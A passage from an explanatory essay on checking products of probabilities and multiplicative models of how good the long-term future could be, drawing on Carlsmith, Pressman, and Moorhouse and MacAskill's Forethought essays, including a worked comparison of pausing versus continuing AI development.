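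The width of the range also shows whether more research could matter. An estimate of 0.40 is worth investigating before an irreversible decision if it might move to 0.20 or 0.60, but not if it will stay near 0.40. The width is only useful if it accounts for correlations between the inputs. Carlsmith found that sampling each premise separately narrowed his range of 1% to 40% somewhat, but noted that this missed some of the correlations.

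### Checking a product

Both ways of estimating the probability that all the conditions hold have known errors, so it is worth using both and looking for the reason when their answers differ.

1. **Estimate the whole first.** Write down a direct answer before multiplying, because it is hard to ignore the product once you have seen it. For Pressman's list, a direct answer above 0.8, the upper limit found earlier, is an example of the conjunction fallacy.

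2. **Regroup the list.** Combine conditions that belong together and estimate each group afresh. Pressman's three conditions for wanting fun multiply to 0.648. A reader who asks the single question "would conscious successors who have company want to have fun?" might say 0.8, which raises the product from 0.46 to 0.57. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much bias, since he was so used to thinking in terms of the six. Someone who has never seen the original list would provide a better test.

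3. **Turn the list around.** For each condition, work out the share of all futures in which it is the first to fail, as in the table for Bentham's Bulldog. In that table, ordinary training accounts for 63 of the 97 percentage points of safety. Anyone who finds that implausible knows which estimate to question.

4. **Convert the direct answer into an average.** With six conditions, take its sixth root. A direct answer of 0.7 requires an average of 0.94 for each condition, given all the earlier ones, while Pressman's estimates average about 0.88. It may be easier to say which of these two averages looks wrong than to choose between 0.7 and 0.46.

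5. **Look for the cause of the gap.** If the product is much lower than the direct answer, some estimates may be too cautious or may not assume the earlier conditions, or the list may include something that a good future doesn't need. The direct answer may also be too high because the whole makes a good story. If the product is much higher, the list probably lacks a condition that the direct answer took into account.

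Carlsmith reports that Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its survey whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Someone who can't explain such a difference should give both numbers, because averaging them would hide the disagreement without showing which one is wrong.

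## When conditions are met by degrees, and what to improve first

Most of the properties on these lists come in degrees. A civilization can be fairly free or slightly varied, and asking whether it "is varied" forces an arbitrary cut-off. **Multiplicative value** avoids the cut-off by scoring each condition from 0 to 1 and multiplying the scores:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

The conjunctive rule is the special case in which every score is either 0 or 1. If the scores are independent, the expected value is the product of their averages, so treating Pressman's six estimates as average scores instead of probabilities still gives an expected value of 0.46. But the value is spread differently across futures. Under the conjunctive rule, 46% of futures are perfect and the rest are worthless, whereas with scores in between, there may be many mediocre futures and no perfect ones.

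### Five factors between 0 and 1

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use this rule to explain how one flaw could ruin an otherwise wonderful future. They suggest that the goodness of a future might be the product of factors like happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity.

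Their scale gives 0 to human extinction with no valuable successor and 1 to the "best feasible" future, which is better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

In their toy model, each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. The median is only 0.009, because a few very good futures raise the average. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, just above the average, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48.

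Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the best feasible value in this example, so a mostly great future needs at least 0.24. To find out how many futures reach that, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, −ln x has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens once an hour on average. The sum for five factors is then the waiting time for the fifth event. A future is worth more than v if the fifth event arrives within L = −ln v hours. Subtracting the chances of zero, one, two, three and four events in that time gives

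P(V > v) = 1 − v × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24).

For v = 0.24, L is 1.427 and the bracket is 4.103, so the probability is 1 − 0.985, or about 1.5%. The essay's formal definition of "best feasible" uses the 99.99th centile instead of the 99.9th. Using that centile would raise the top value to 0.64 and lower the share of mostly great futures to 0.6%.

A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* shows how a future can do well on average and still be nearly worthless. Its six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. The five scores other than 0.03 multiply to 0.71.

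But a single terrible score is not the main reason great futures are rare in the model. The next table applies three rules to the same five random factors.

| Value of a future | Average | 99.9th centile | Share of futures at least half as good as that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |
| Smallest of the five scores | 0.17 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Product of the five scores | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |

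The smallest of five scores averages 1/6, more than five times the average product. So even someone who thinks a future is only as good as its worst feature would give a much higher estimate than the model's. The product is lower because it also counts the smaller shortcomings. For example, five scores of 0.7 multiply to 0.17, even though no single score is disastrous.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with two comparisons. Wealth is distributed roughly as a product of many factors would be, and people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. They also suggest that someone whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. The first comparison is weak evidence, because money is a means, and the way talent and luck combine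 to produce it doesn't show how happiness and freedom combine in a good future. The second is more relevant, but it only shows that one bad problem can greatly reduce wellbeing. A life with chronic pain and good friends isn't close to worthless, as it would be if the low score for pain brought the whole product down to almost nothing.

### Testing the assumptions

The results depend heavily on the **uniform distribution** of scores. Suppose each score is instead the highest of nine random draws between 0 and 1, as if a civilization could try nine approaches to each problem and keep the best. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the average value from 0.03 to 0.59. The 99.9th centile is now 0.92, and 82% of futures are at least half as good as the one at that centile, compared with 1.5% before. Value is the product of the scores in both cases, so a reader who accepts that rule can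 think either that most futures are mostly great or that almost none are, depending on how well they think civilizations usually do on each factor.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the uniform distribution as an illustration, not a forecast. Their claim about narrow targets explicitly concerns futures in which nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome.

The results also depend on whether the factors are independent. If all five always had the same score, the average value would be 1/6 and 13% of futures would be mostly great. If the factors were moderately correlated, the results would fall between these and the results for independent factors.

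The third assumption is that **each factor has a meaningful zero**, in addition to the zero for the whole future, which is extinction. Because the scores multiply, a zero on diversity must mean that the future is no better than extinction, however happy and free its people are. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of ideal, which is much weaker. If such a future is worth 0.4, the diversity factor should run from 0.4 to 1.

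Moving the zero can change the result a lot, as it did for income in the Human Development Index. In the list of six, suppose the zero for the factor that scored 0.03 should have been lower by a quarter of the scale's length. The score becomes 0.28/1.25, or 0.22, and the value of the future rises from 0.021 to 0.16, even though nothing about the future has changed. Anyone who uses multiplicative value should therefore describe what a zero on each factor would look like and ask whether they would be indifferent between that and extinction.

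Negative scores cause the worst problem, because two of them multiply to a positive value. Some futures are worse than extinction, so the happiness score can reasonably fall below zero when suffering outweighs happiness. If the justice score can also be negative, a future that scores −0.5 on both has a value of (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25, which ranks a cruel and miserable civilization above extinction.

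Allowing only one factor to be negative prevents this, and it works well for some factors. Total utilitarians value a future at the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing. The number of beings can't be negative, and having more miserable beings does make things worse. The rule works badly for factors like autonomy. If happiness is −0.5, reducing autonomy from 1 to 0.1 changes the value from −0.5 to −0.05, so under this rule, taking freedom away from people who are suffering counts as an improvement. The alternative is to add up the good things and the bad things separately, but then the value is no longer a simple product.

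In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online Q&A about Forethought's essays, Moorhouse explained that the series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because they are very unlikely or don't matter. He also warned that a small number doesn't necessarily mean a bleak future. On this scale, a future worth 0.00001 could still be far better than today's world, and all the joy and discovery in it would be real. The 0.03 in the toy model measures how much better things could have been.

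### How value grows with resources

*No Easy Eutopia* has a second argument that great futures are a small target. It depends on how the greatest achievable value grows as a civilization gains resources, not on multiplying factors. The test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives on Earth or nearby, without war, environmental destruction or much animal suffering. Most people would probably call that a great success.

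On a **linear** view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. They also think the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than nearly all others, just as a few works of art or scientific papers get most of the attention. If so, even a future that used all the galaxies would have to put most of its resources to almost exactly the right use to achieve most of the possible value.

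On a **bounded** view, value approaches a ceiling, and more of the same good thing eventually adds very little. This seems to make great futures easier to reach, but the details matter:

- If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is tiny compared with everything that may exist elsewhere. A small enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so in practice the view is linear.
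- If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and good and bad things each have their own ceiling, then a little badness is enough to spoil a huge civilization. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling for good things. By symmetry, one star system's worth of terrible things gets more than halfway to the limit for bad things. A civilization spread over 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if one part in 10²² of it went badly.
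- If the ceiling applies to humanity's difference after subtracting the bad from the good, great futures are fairly easy to reach. But a million galaxies of flourishing, a million galaxies of equally intense suffering and a single common-sense utopia would then add up to a mostly great future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the last result strange and conclude that views that make great futures easy to reach are probably wrong. A reader of their summary proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. This avoids the strange result, because one more happy star system barely changes the average. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a similar view, and that the reader's version would probably imply that near-term extinction is good. This is because the reader set no limit on how bad a future could be, so a small chance of an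 enormous, miserable population could outweigh everything else.

This argument strengthens the case for a small target because it also applies to people who reject multiplicative value. Its weakest step is the one about separate ceilings. People are usually drawn to a bounded view because a common-sense utopia seems nearly as good as a future needs to be. They would probably also be unwilling to let one bad star system in 10²² cancel a universe of happy ones, and could reject separate ceilings for that reason. Every bounded view has a conclusion that is hard to accept, and so does the linear view, as Pressman's choice below shows.

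### Why a small target can still be likely

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same two authors, warns against concluding that great futures are unlikely. The chance of hitting a target at random is little guide to the chance that a process aimed at it will succeed. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers looked for those few. Similarly, very few genomes code for working wings, but wings have evolved more than once.

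Taking the highest of nine draws, as in the earlier example, is a simple case of aiming. It raises the share of mostly great futures from 1.5% to 82% without changing the five factors or the rule.

The essay considers two ways people might aim successfully. In the first, most people with power come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. The authors doubt this will happen, because different starting points can lead to different conclusions even when nobody makes a mistake. Most people today agree that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any goal, and the agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty of them.

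In the second route, some people hold the right view and trade with the rest. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. For each side, this might be nearly as good as getting everything it wanted. The authors consider trade the more promising route, although it could fail if a few people hold all the power or if groups threaten to create things that others find terrible.

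MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to close to 10% because of the considerations in the essay, and later settled on 5% to 10%. Most of the increase came from thinking about what people will aim for, rather than from deciding that the target was larger.

### What to improve first

Under multiplicative value, improving one factor is worth the size of the improvement times the product of all the others:

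gain in V = (gain in xᵢ) × V/xᵢ

In the list of six scores, the five factors other than the lowest (0.03) multiply to 0.71, so adding 0.05 to the lowest raises the value by 0.035. The five factors other than the one at 0.87 multiply to only 0.024, so adding 0.05 to that one raises the value by 0.001. Under an additive rule with equal shares, both improvements would raise the value by the same amount.

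The same formula applies to probabilities under the conjunctive rule when the conditions are independent. An extra percentage point for consciousness adds 0.0058 to Pressman's product, and one for caring adds 0.0047. These gains are close because all six estimates are high. The total possible gains differ much more. Making consciousness certain would add 0.115, while making caring certain would add less than 0.005.

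*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) applies the idea to a product of two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. *Convergence and Compromise* uses the example of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Raising Surviving by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, while raising Flourishing by one point adds 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008.

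That doesn't settle where to put the next hour of work, because a point of Flourishing may be harder to gain. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks Flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably the less tractable one. With these numbers, work on survival should come first if a point of Flourishing takes more than eight times as much effort as a point of survival.

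When several factors have the same average, spreading effort across them is better in principle. A footnote to *How to make the future better*, another essay in the series, points out that a product is largest when its terms are equal. Suppose five factors each average 0.5, and a total improvement of 0.5 can be divided among them. Giving it all to one factor produces 1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.063, while giving 0.1 to each produces 0.6⁵ = 0.078. But for a total improvement of 0.05, the results are 0.0344 and 0.0345. A person or organization that can make only a small difference therefore loses almost nothing by specializing, and probably gains more from expertise.

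The average benefit of an improvement can also hide large differences between futures. In the toy model, raising one factor from 0 to 1 adds 1/16 to a future's value on average, because 1/16 is the average product of the other four. Nearly half of that gain comes from the tenth of futures in which the other four turn out best, and the improvement adds very little when they turn out badly.

Carl Shulman, who has written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the moral status of digital minds, made this into an objection in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), which summarizes the essay. He argued that if value is the product of very many factors, people will still get many of them wrong after any improvement. Even a tenfold increase in the value of the future, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible future, would add almost nothing. He thought it was more valuable to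 protect futures that would otherwise go well, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship with strange values.

MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are 100 factors, but may not be if there are five. The arithmetic supports both of them. If each factor averages 0.5, making one of them perfect doubles the expected value. That adds 0.03 with five factors, 0.001 with ten, and about 10⁻³⁰ with 100. By comparison, moving one percentage point of probability from a worthless future to an ideal one adds 0.01, which is less than the gain with five factors and ten times the gain with ten. MacAskill suggested that the best opportunities may lie where value is a product of only a few factors.

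He added two more possibilities. People could focus on futures where every factor but one is already right, since the remaining factor matters most there. It is hard to know in advance which factor that will be. Or they could improve all the factors together. A better process for making decisions might help with digital minds, the use of space and the balance between happiness and variety. If it raised each of five scores by 10%, their product would rise by 61%.

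MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, adds that if the factors rise and fall together, the expected value increases even if no factor improves on average. In the five-factor model, it rises from 1/32 to 1/6. MacAskill notes that one decision-maker who controls everything could therefore be better than many, even if they did somewhat worse on each factor. In the toy model, the single decision-maker could score 28% lower on each factor and the expected value would be the same as with many decision-makers.

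MacAskill calls the argument intriguing but thinks it needs careful handling, given the terrible record of centralized power. The model leaves out part of what makes that record terrible, because none of its scores can fall below zero. In the model, a ruler who gets everything wrong does no more damage than one who gets a single thing wrong. If futures can be worse than extinction, linking all the decisions together also raises the chance of the worst futures. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that nothing is worse than zero, which Moorhouse and MacAskill made for simplicity.

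MacAskill accepts Shulman's reasoning when a future is easy to get right because people will discover what is good and pursue it, but not when it is easy because value has a low ceiling. A common-sense utopia might be worth 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on a linear one, but 1 stands for a different amount of value on each scale. So moving from 0.7 to 0.8 on the bounded scale isn't automatically a larger gain than moving from 0.0001 to 0.0002 on the linear one.

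Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this matters by comparing two options. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, with the rest split evenly between the best feasible future and extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the dystopia is as bad as the best future is good, the cautious option is worth 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6 on the linear view. On a view with a ceiling and an equal floor, they are worth 0.77 and 0.6. Someone who is unsure which view is right has to decide how to convert one scale into the other, and Moorhouse and MacAskill found that different reasonable methods favor different options.

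### How precise the estimate has to be

An estimate only needs to be precise enough to settle the choice that depends on it. In Pressman's choice between two buttons, pausing AI development carries a 15% chance of permanent industrial collapse after a nuclear war, and continuing it carries a 10% chance of an AI takeover.

Pressman compares the two bad outcomes by counting years of life. After the war, a population of 580 million, about the number alive in 1600, might last a million years, for a total of 5.8 × 10¹⁴ life-years. For the successors, Pressman uses Bostrom's lower bound of 10³⁴ years for the human life that the reachable universe could support.

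If value is linear in life-years, the second number overwhelms any doubt about the successors. Suppose that valuable successors are worth 70% as much as humans, as Pressman assumes, and that the others are worth nothing. An AI takeover is then better than the collapse if the probability that the successors are valuable exceeds

5.8 × 10¹⁴ / (0.7 × 10³⁴) ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁰.

Pressman's 0.46 and one third both pass, and one in a billion would too. Listing the conditions and checking whether they are independent makes no difference to this comparison.

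The full choice is even more lopsided. Let a future in which humans settle the universe be worth 1, and let q be the probability that successors are valuable. The collapse is worth practically nothing on this scale, so pausing has an expected value of 0.85. Continuing has an expected value of

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.7 × q,

which is at least 0.90 even if q is zero. On these numbers, continuing is better even if the successors are certain to be paperclip makers, simply because a 10% risk is smaller than a 15% one. Pressman would pause in that case, so that preference can't come from counting expected life-years. It doesn't come from counting the deaths of people alive today either, since Pressman's war kills about 95% of them and the pause therefore kills 14% on average, compared with 10% for continuing.

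The estimate of q starts to matter if the pause is safer than Pressman assumes. If the pause has an 8% risk of collapse, continuing is better only if q is above 0.29. At a 5% risk, q has to be above 0.71, and below 3% no value of q is high enough. Changing q from 0.46 to one third affects the decision only if the risk of collapse is between about 6.8% and 7.7%. Better estimates of the two buttons' risks would therefore improve the decision more than estimating the probability for boredom to a second decimal place.

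Pressman thought that people are generally not pure utilitarians, and that using the size of the universe to excuse successors who have only a small percentage of what we want would be a kind of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. But Pressman also objected to people who reflexively treat every future without humans as worthless.

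The warning applies to linear value in general. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of producing a nearly ideal future and otherwise ends in extinction. On linear views, the gamble is better by a huge margin. They point out that someone can accept this and still think it wrong to take such a gamble, because a theory of which outcomes are better doesn't have to determine which risks people may impose on others.

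A bounded view changes the calculation by giving the collapsed civilization a substantial value, c. Pausing is then worth 0.85 + 0.15c, and continuing is better only if

q > (0.15c − 0.05) / 0.07.

| Value of the collapsed civilization (c) | Continuing is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.33 | Any value |
| 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 or more | No value is high enough |

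Someone who would pause to avoid paperclip makers but otherwise accepts this calculation must think that c is above one third. For that person, the estimate of q matters. At c = 0.5 the threshold is 0.36, so even Pressman's final adjustment, which lowers the estimate from 0.46 to one third, changes the choice. Pressman thought the adjustment left the choice unchanged. With these risks, that is true unless c is between about 0.49 and 0.55.

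Some bounded views make c much smaller. Suppose N life-years are worth N/(N + h), so that h life-years reach half the ceiling. For the collapsed civilization to be worth 0.5, h has to be 5.8 × 10¹⁴, which a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people would reach in 5,800 years. If h is 10²⁰, c is about 0.000006 and the answer is the same as on the linear view. The collapsed civilization would also be poor, so a life-year there might count for less, and the ceiling would then have to be even lower for c to be 0.5.
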